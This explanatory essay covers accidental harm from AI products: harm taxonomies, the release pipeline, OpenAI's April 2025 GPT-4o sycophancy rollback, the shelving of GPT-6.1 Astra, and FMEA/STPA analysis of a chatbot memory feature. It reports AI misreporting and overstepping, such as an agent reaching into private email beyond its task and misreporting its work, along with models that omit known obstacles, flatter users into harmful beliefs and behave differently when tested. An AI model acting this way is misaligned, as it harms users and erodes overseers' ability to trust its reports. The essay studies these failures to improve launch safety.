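# Anticipating accidental large-scale harm from AI products

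## Accidental harm, misuse and threat models

Accidental harm from an AI product is harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. A chatbot can cause it by repeatedly agreeing with a deluded user, and a coding tool can cause it by deleting the wrong files. Misuse is using a product to cause harm deliberately, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails. The damage may look the same in both cases.

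The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. With that many users, an ordinary product decision can cause widespread accidental harm. The decision may be to release a new model version, change a default setting, let memory carry over between conversations, or give wider permissions to an agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools instead of only answering). Any such change counts as a feature launch once it reaches users.

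### Hazards and threat models

A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm in some conditions. For example, a partly self-driving car is in a hazardous state when its driver has stopped watching the road. The car may travel thousands of miles this way before something appears in its lane that the software cannot handle, and it crashes. Safety engineers therefore look for hazards as well as counting crashes.

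Writers on AI use "hazard" more loosely. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that in AI it is often a model's capability, property or tendency. That definition fits sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. But it leaves out the conditions, and whether a tendency causes harm depends a lot on those. Flattery that only irritates a novelist may be dangerous to someone having a psychotic episode.

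A threat model is a written account of how a harm could come about, step by step, and whom it would affect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into development, diffusion (the system becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. Its worked example is a criminal who sends phishing emails, but the same steps fit an accident just as well. Suppose a company builds a memory feature for its chatbot and switches it on for everyone. A user in the middle of a breakdown returns every evening to the same false belief. The chatbot, remembering the earlier conversations, confirms the belief each time, and the user eventually gives up a job because of it. The company could intervene at several points. It could leave the memory off by default, train the model to question the belief, or make sure that somebody notices the pattern.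 Bernardi and colleagues concede that in an accident the "initial harm" is partly a matter of stipulation. Here it could be the first confirming reply or the point at which the belief hardens, and the choice determines what a developer would have to measure.

The term "threat modelling" can lead teams to overlook accidents. In computer security, a threat model starts from an attacker, and AI developers have largely adopted this approach. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin also distinguishes the two terms, because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor and some AI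 risks have no clear one. A team that begins every exercise by asking who the attacker is will never come up with the memory feature scenario, since nobody in it intends harm. The term is useful for accidents only in the broader sense used by Bernardi and colleagues, a model of one possible causal pathway.

### How researchers classify AI harm

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse, where people use AI unethically (most clearly with malice), and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division was too narrow because it focuses on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use the technology. Their test is to imagine one person behaving better, such as a more careful engineer or a less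 malicious user. If the level of risk would hardly change, the cause is structural.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows how structural pressures can contribute to an accident. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but a structural account, which considers these pressures, explains why a better vision system would not have prevented it.

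*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), keeps misuse and structural risk as categories but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment covers harm that the system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" is used loosely enough to include biases learnt during training. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without such knowledge, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. Accidental harm, in the sense of harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, can fall into either category.

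Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. This is a fair argument about severe harm, by which they mean harm to humanity as a whole, but it doesn't cover a product that leaves fifty thousand people somewhat worse off, and they don't claim it does. They say severe risks need separate treatment because nobody can wait to observe them in the wild before deciding what to do. A developer can wait to observe smaller harms, but the first users will suffer them in the meantime.

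Both of these schemes start from concepts, but Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started from cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* identifies six mechanisms, based on more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Three are intentional: harm by design, where the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose; misuse; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional.

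An *AI failure* is an error, malfunction or bias in the system itself. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated hours for more than 19% of the people on the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

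In a *failure of human oversight*, a person who should catch the system's error misses it. A testing company used voice recognition to detect cheating on an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took for their visas. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff had to agree to invalidate a result, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the company's findings. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the software too much, though it is unclear what training they had.

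*Integration harm* can occur even when a system works as intended. Starbucks introduced software that scheduled shifts based on predicted customer demand at each store. The software did what the company wanted, but baristas' schedules changed at short notice and their weekly hours varied widely.

The distinction matters because each case needed a different check. Proper testing of the Arkansas algorithm could have found the fault. In the visa case, somebody had to add up the decisions, because a rate of 97% is clearly absurd but can't be seen in any single file. Testing the accuracy of the Starbucks software would not have revealed the problem, but talking to a few shift workers probably would have.

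Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, and unintentional mechanisms caused most of the 200. These proportions may be skewed, because the database depends on journalists and so favours striking events. Slow harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear in it.

### Two routes to large scale

The total harm from a feature is roughly the number of uses, times the share of uses that go wrong, times the average damage from each failure. A popular product has an enormous number of uses, so it can cause large-scale harm through minor failures that happen often or severe ones that happen rarely.

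Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, are an example of small but frequent accidental harm. The start-up Oumi tested them for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches. The Decoder reported in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* that 85% of the answers were correct in the first round and 91% in the second, four months later, after Google had upgraded the model. TechSpot applied the remaining error rate of about one in ten to some 5 trillion searches a year and estimated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour.

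The arithmetic is easy to check (5 trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour), but the estimate is surely too high. It assumes that every search produces an AI answer and that people's searches are as hard as the test questions, which came from an OpenAI benchmark of particularly tricky questions. Google said the study had "serious holes", and Oumi's own checking model can also err. The study also didn't measure how often people would have been misled without the AI answers. Still, even a tenth of the estimate would be more than 5 million errors an hour. Most of them do almost no harm. For example, one answer gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. The worry is about the same error rate on questions of medicine or money, with the harm spread across so many people that no single victim has reason to complain.

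The best numbers on rare but grave accidental harm come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", the potential to lead a user to false beliefs. The classifiers rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with an assumed 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. This rate measures potential because the conversations seldom showed what the user went on to believe or do. However, 0.048% of conversations did contain signs that a user had come to hold a false belief, such as acting on it, and Sharma and colleagues consider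 that figure a likely lower bound.

Milder forms were more frequent in the same data, appearing in one of every 50 to 70 conversations, according to The Decoder. A test of a thousand conversations would, on average, contain more than a dozen mild cases and less than one severe case.

### Why unintended harm may still be foreseeable

An unintended harm may still have been foreseeable, a distinction people often miss when a company says it never meant the harm to happen. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum from consequences nobody could have foreseen to plain malice. Many incidents fall in between and result from negligence or even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Outsiders rarely know what a company discussed before launch, so Hoffmann classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Readers can therefore infer very little about blame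 from that label.

Foreseeable misuse is harmful use by ordinary users that a developer could reasonably have expected from a feature's design. It can be hard to distinguish from an accident. The inattentive driver, for example, is at fault for not supervising the car, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and car makers can know this. The US road safety agency calls the problem "automation complacency" and attributes it at least partly to inappropriate design choices by manufacturers. Its investigators found many crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Hoffmann's own scheme is inconsistent on this point, listing driver-assistance accidents under AI failures in one place and under failures of human oversight in another.

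The harder cases are those in which the user intends the harmful act and does it because a button made it easy, as when people used the image-editing tool of xAI's chatbot Grok on photographs of strangers. One view is that these cases are simply misuse, because the user chose the act. Shah and colleagues and Bernardi and colleagues both separate misuse from accident by intent. In practical support of this view, Hoffmann notes that developers cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, and that a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. The opposing view follows from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that such analyses tend to focus on the last step in the causal chain. An analysis that stops at the user leaves out the design decision that put the button there.

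The second view seems the better guide for anyone planning a launch. Intent concerns the user at the moment of use, while foreseeability concerns what the developer could have predicted months earlier, so one event can be both deliberate misuse and a predictable result of the design. The word "reasonably" limits foreseeable uses to those a sensible person would expect if thousands of ordinary people had the feature, which is a much shorter list than everything that might go wrong.

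The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares twelve safety frameworks published by companies. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI rather than accidental harm. Only the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a separate heading for harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", with insecure computer code as an example.

### The steps of a release

A new version of an AI product usually passes through several checks before it reaches the public. The first is offline evaluation, which tests the model on a fixed set of prompts before real users see it. Testers may also red-team the system by trying to make it fail, usually in the role of an attacker. Offline evaluation is cheap and repeatable, and it finds common faults. However, results before release do not reliably predict what happens in use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation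 gap". Models are also increasingly likely to detect that they are being tested and to behave differently.

The developer may then run an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who keep the old one. The test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Their data came from users who chose to give feedback, so the finding may not hold for everyone, but it suggests that an A/B test scored on approval could favour the more harmful version.

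Some of these results are launch-blocking, meaning they can stop a release. Others are only recorded, and a worrying one changes nothing unless someone with authority acts on it.

In a staged rollout, the developer releases the new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if monitoring shows no problem. Shah and colleagues list staged deployment among their four main remedies for AI mistakes. It limits how many people encounter a fault but does not make the fault less likely. At Sharma and colleagues' rate, a release to 1% of those 100 million daily conversations would still produce about 760 severe cases a day, which is enough for the developer to find if it looks for them.

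Monitoring continues after the full release, through automated classifiers, user reports and the developer's own review of what comes in. It can only detect harm that leaves a record. In the Claude data, some users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. If a user has the same regret but never returns to the conversation, a classifier has no way to detect it there.

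## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for sycophancy in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI then published two explanations, an unusually detailed public record for a failed launch. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), goes through the launch review and explains why no step stopped the update.

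OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For example, it might have encouraged someone furious with a sister to cut her off, when a better model would have suggested waiting before deciding. Neither OpenAI nor the people asking for advice intended these effects.

### From rollout to rollback

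The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle change, so it made no announcement and put little detail in the release notes. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour.

Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick to release because it changed only text, but it was a partial fix because the trained model stayed the same. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. That took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults, so some people probably still had the sycophantic version on Tuesday.

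OpenAI responded quickly, but the two days of monitoring came after the update had reached everyone. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had paused the rollout at 1% of them, some 5 million people a week would have had the new version, surely enough for complaints to surface. But a pause would have helped only if somebody had read those complaints. OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group of users in an A/B test, and the results were favourable.

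Neither explanation includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### How changes that looked good separately combined

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its teams tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model.

After building the basic model, OpenAI trains it further in two main stages. In the first, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The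 weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

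Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two proposed changes each shift the total by 0.12 in favour of flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher, so a test of that change finds nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. To find this fault, a developer has to test the changes together, but only in the combination it means to release. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but it had no measure of sycophancy.

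This explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" a week after the launch. The company did not report the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The role of memory is even less certain. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

In its first, simpler explanation, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two accounts are broadly consistent. People rate an answer when they read it, and they may discover only weeks later that the advice was bad. Sharma and colleagues' later findings on thumbs-up ratings for Claude suggest that the problem is not limited to ChatGPT.

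### What each review step missed

The update went through OpenAI's usual layers of review. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy before the update. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were also studying mirroring, where a chatbot copies a user's manner or mood, and emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, duties or well-being. But none of this work was yet part of the launch process, and nobody had turned the Model Spec's rule into a test that a new model had to pass.

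The safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Sycophantic replies to ordinary users often fall into neither category, because people also seek encouragement for bad ideas about money, work and family. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

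OpenAI ran two further checks only on certain launches. It tested potential frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also organised red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. OpenAI did not say whether the April update went through either check. The company expected the update to be subtle, so it may well not have counted as a frontier model or a risky new kind of product. Even if it had, the test for cyberattack and bioweapon capabilities would not have detected flattery.

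The A/B test was the best step for learning how real people would react, but it gave the most misleading result. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by usage patterns. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so those ratings were no longer an independent check on it. Training a model to win approval tends to raise its scores on measures of approval, however it wins that approval.

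An A/B test also can't show that the old model was already bad, because it only compares the new model with the old one. If each of five updates makes a chatbot slightly more flattering, every comparison may look acceptable even though the total change is large.

The human testers came closest to finding the fault. Before each launch, experienced model designers talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

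### Engagement figures against the testers' judgement

The test results were good, but a few experts were uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call".

The testers and the A/B test were measuring different things. The testers had noticed something in the model's manner, which may have been why the user figures were favourable. A larger A/B test would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but not whether it was good for them. The decision to rely on the user data was still understandable at the time, because this works when the testers and the metric measure the same thing. A handful of testers may dislike a new style that most people enjoy, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. User data also corrects for the narrow tastes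 of people who build chatbots for a living.

OpenAI could also have put off the decision to launch or cancel while it asked the uneasy testers for examples, wrote a few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something unwise, and compared the old and new models' replies. This would have taken days at most.

In November 2025, the *New York Times* published an investigation that gives a more critical account of the same decision. The Star reprinted its opening as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and The Decoder summarised the findings in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. According to the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In A/B tests for the April update, a version known internally as "HH" performed best because its users came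 back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its own vibe check, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

OpenAI and the newspaper disagree most sharply about the warning. OpenAI wrote that testers had a vague sense that something was wrong but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while the newspaper reported that a whole team identified the problem and objected. OpenAI's statement, which concerns "internal hands-on testing", could still be literally true if sycophancy was not on the testers' list but a team raised it in discussion. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's post would not guess that the team in charge of tone had opposed the launch.

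The accounts of the metric differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures, which would include return visits, but it described the result as users liking the model. That sounds more innocent than users coming back more often, because people also come back to things that are bad for them.

The accounts also differ on when the sycophancy began. OpenAI described the version it restored as having "more balanced responses", but according to The Decoder, that version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's reprint. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though The Decoder does not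 tie these specifically to the April update. If the March version was already sycophantic, the update made an existing problem worse, and the rollback returned users to a milder form of it.

There are reasons to be cautious about both accounts. OpenAI knew first-hand what had happened, but it was explaining its own mistake during a public backlash. The newspaper was more detached and had more time, but it was describing internal discussions from outside the company.

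The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If nobody recognised the sycophancy, a good test for it would have prevented the launch. But if a team recognised it and was overruled, managers would have had one more result to overrule, and the company needed to change who could block a launch.

The newspaper's account seems to deserve more weight on this point, because OpenAI admits that testers had doubts before the launch and that it released the update anyway.

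### What OpenAI promised to change

In its longer explanation, OpenAI committed itself to the following changes:

- It would approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems of hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking. It would do so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process.
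- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches over a model's behaviour is the most important, because the others mostly give decision-makers better information, which they could still ignore. Explicit approval also makes somebody responsible for a model's personality, whereas previously an update could go out because no formal test had failed. But OpenAI did not say who would make the final decision, or how much unease among testers would be enough to block a launch.

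The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The newer GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities that month. Its first explanation had listed a choice of personalities among the remedies, so this did not break a promise. However, a target for daily users rewards much the same thing as the return visits that had reportedly favoured HH.

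OpenAI's later safety documents show more progress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions, mental health (tested with simulated users), and hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. No heading in its chapters on model safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy or emotional reliance, though tests for them may come under other headings.

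The company has also documented at least some of its smaller updates. In October 2026, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for a routine revision of two existing models, with sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception. It had released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 without even announcing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar it missed

The main promise was publicly tested on September 28, 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the report the same day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the reasons were that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

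Other reports of OpenAI's explanation agree. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, and that it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, describes the concerns as being about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately.

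So GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet a standard for its own conduct. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a spreadsheet, and it searches the user's private email for a missing figure, then reports that the figure was already in the spreadsheet. The agent has exceeded its authority and misreported what it did, without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI cited neither sycophancy nor the model's usefulness to criminals.

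OpenAI's treatment of the previous model supports this reading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI strengthened its protections and went ahead with that launch, but it stopped the next one because of the model's bad conduct.

GPT-6 Astra had also performed well on a test of staying within limits. An incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to build the test, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The press reports give no score for GPT-6.1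 Astra on this test, so the size of any decline is unknown.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's process had changed. In spring 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress, but in September 2026, concerns about deception helped to stop a major launch. Deception was also one of the behaviours the company had promised to treat as launch-blocking.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence about sycophancy, where the promise is harder to keep. Customers have obvious reasons to dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company has limited commercial reason to release one. A flattering chatbot, however, can improve the metrics a company uses to measure success. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had done well in A/B tests, so the case does not show that the company would now withhold a popular update because its testers objected.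 OpenAI may also have become strict about agents more because of the Hugging Face incident than because of the GPT-4o affair.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 makes it harder to tell how serious a fault must be to block a launch. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That is also a fault in accurate reporting, but this time it did not block the launch. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since the fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. But without a published threshold, or scores for the shelved model, outsiders cannot check why OpenAI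 released one model and not the other.

Several experts raised this problem when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

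Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause. This also applies to the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised in 2025. A model could learn to pass a fixed set of flattery prompts and still give in to a user over weeks of personal conversation. OpenAI admitted after the rollback that such deeply personal use had not been a primary focus.

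## Failure and hazard analysis of an AI feature

OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the model didn't have to pass a test for it. Safety engineers in other industries try to avoid this kind of gap by writing down, before release, what could go wrong, why, and what would stop it. Two of their methods come up often in work on AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a product can fail and scores each one. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and looks for unsafe control actions across the whole system, including its people.

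A chatbot feature that remembers past conversations is a good example for both methods because it can cause harm when it breaks and also when it works as designed.

### How FMEA works

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, in military technology and then in the Apollo programme, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) recount in *From Silos to Systems*. An earlier work on AI and safety engineering, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), divides the method into seven steps:

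1. List the functions of the product.
2. For each function, identify the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often the failure is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify any controls that would reveal the failure, and score how hard it would be to detect, from 1 to 10.
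6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which can range from 1 to 1,000.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

A high detection score has to mean that the failure is hard to detect, as *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) specifies. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, giving 10 to a failure that people are most likely to notice. Taken literally, their wording would make an obvious fault look more dangerous than a hidden one.

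The team also has to define what each score means, and scales from other industries don't work well for a chatbot. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a scale whose lowest occurrence score, 1, corresponds to a frequency of 0.01%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures a day and still get the lowest occurrence score.

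### The memory feature in an FMEA

The memory feature has four main functions. It saves useful facts from a conversation, keeps them up to date, retrieves the relevant ones for a new conversation, and deletes them when the user asks. A full FMEA would have several rows for each function. The table shows two rows, with invented scores.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Risk priority number |
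|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a memory on request | A copy survives and turns up in a later conversation | A violent partner, using a shared tablet, learns that the user plans to leave | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Keep memories up to date | The chatbot relies on an old preference | A new vegetarian gets recipes with meat | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |

If an occurrence score of 3 means one user in 100,000 each year and 8 means one in 20, then with 100 million users the deletion fault would affect about 1,000 people a year and the outdated preference about 5 million. A team that ranked problems by number of complaints would fix the outdated preference first. The deletion fault ranks first in FMEA because it is much more serious and because users who have deleted a memory have no reason to check that it is gone.

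The team then looks for the cause. Perhaps the system uses the saved memories to write a short summary of each user, and deleting a memory leaves the summary unchanged. Rebuilding the summary after every deletion might cut the occurrence score from 3 to 1, and the risk priority number from 216 to 72. The severity score would stay at 9, because a leak would be just as dangerous to anyone it still affected.

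This is useful work, and a team could easily skip it in the rush before a launch. But every row begins with a failed function, and a feature can also cause harm when every component works as intended. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the focus on individual components and their failure modes as a distinctive aspect of FMEA.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, when software had made machines too complex to understand one part at a time. In her account, safety depends on how people, equipment and organisations control one another. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA can therefore reveal unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*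 (2025) notes that an AI system may likewise operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards.

The first of STPA's four steps is to decide which losses to prevent. A loss is any outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a loss of privacy or money. For the memory feature, one loss is harm to a user's health, job or relationships.

The analysts then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard for this feature is that the chatbot keeps confirming a user's false belief over many conversations while nobody who could step in knows. In the worst conditions, the user might be in a psychotic episode and living alone.

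Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a constraint, a rule that the system must satisfy. Here, the chatbot must not keep confirming a false belief. A second constraint covers the case in which the first one fails. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, the first constraint is that safeguards must match an AI model's capabilities, and the second is that if they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and respond. For the memory feature, the second constraint is that if the chatbot does keep confirming a false belief, the company must notice and limit the harm.

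The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. In a simplified version for the memory feature:

- The product team decides whether memory is on by default and sets the rules for what the memory component saves and retrieves.
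- The memory component passes relevant past conversations to the chatbot, which uses them in its replies to the user.
- A monitoring classifier reads each conversation separately and sends worrying ones to a review team, which can switch off memory for an account.
- The product team gets feedback from usage figures, ratings and the review team's reports.

The user's place in this diagram isn't always clear. The user controls the chatbot by writing prompts and deleting memories, but the chatbot also steers a user who has come to depend on its advice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found the same difficulty with a medical warning system. A doctor can normally ignore its alerts, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on them, the software is effectively in control. They recommend drawing control relationships according to the context instead of giving each component a fixed role.

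The third step is to go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to one action, in which the memory component passes past conversations to the chatbot.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the memory feature |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The component leaves out the user's remark that a doctor has diagnosed psychosis, so the chatbot has no reason to be careful |
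| The action itself causes a hazard | The component passes on earlier replies in which the chatbot agreed with the false belief, and the next reply builds on them |
| The timing or order is wrong | The component passes on the belief before it has saved the doubts that the user expressed that morning |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The component keeps passing on the belief months after the user has recovered |

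The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen and lead to harm. The second row of the table has several plausible scenarios. The rule for choosing relevant memories may favour subjects that the user raises often, so that an obsession counts as highly relevant. The user may also misunderstand how the feature works, and take thirty evenings of agreement as thirty separate confirmations when the chatbot is partly repeating itself.

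In another scenario, feedback is missing because the classifier reads only one conversation at a time. Each evening's conversation is mild enough to pass, and the pattern appears only across the whole month, so the review team never learns of it.

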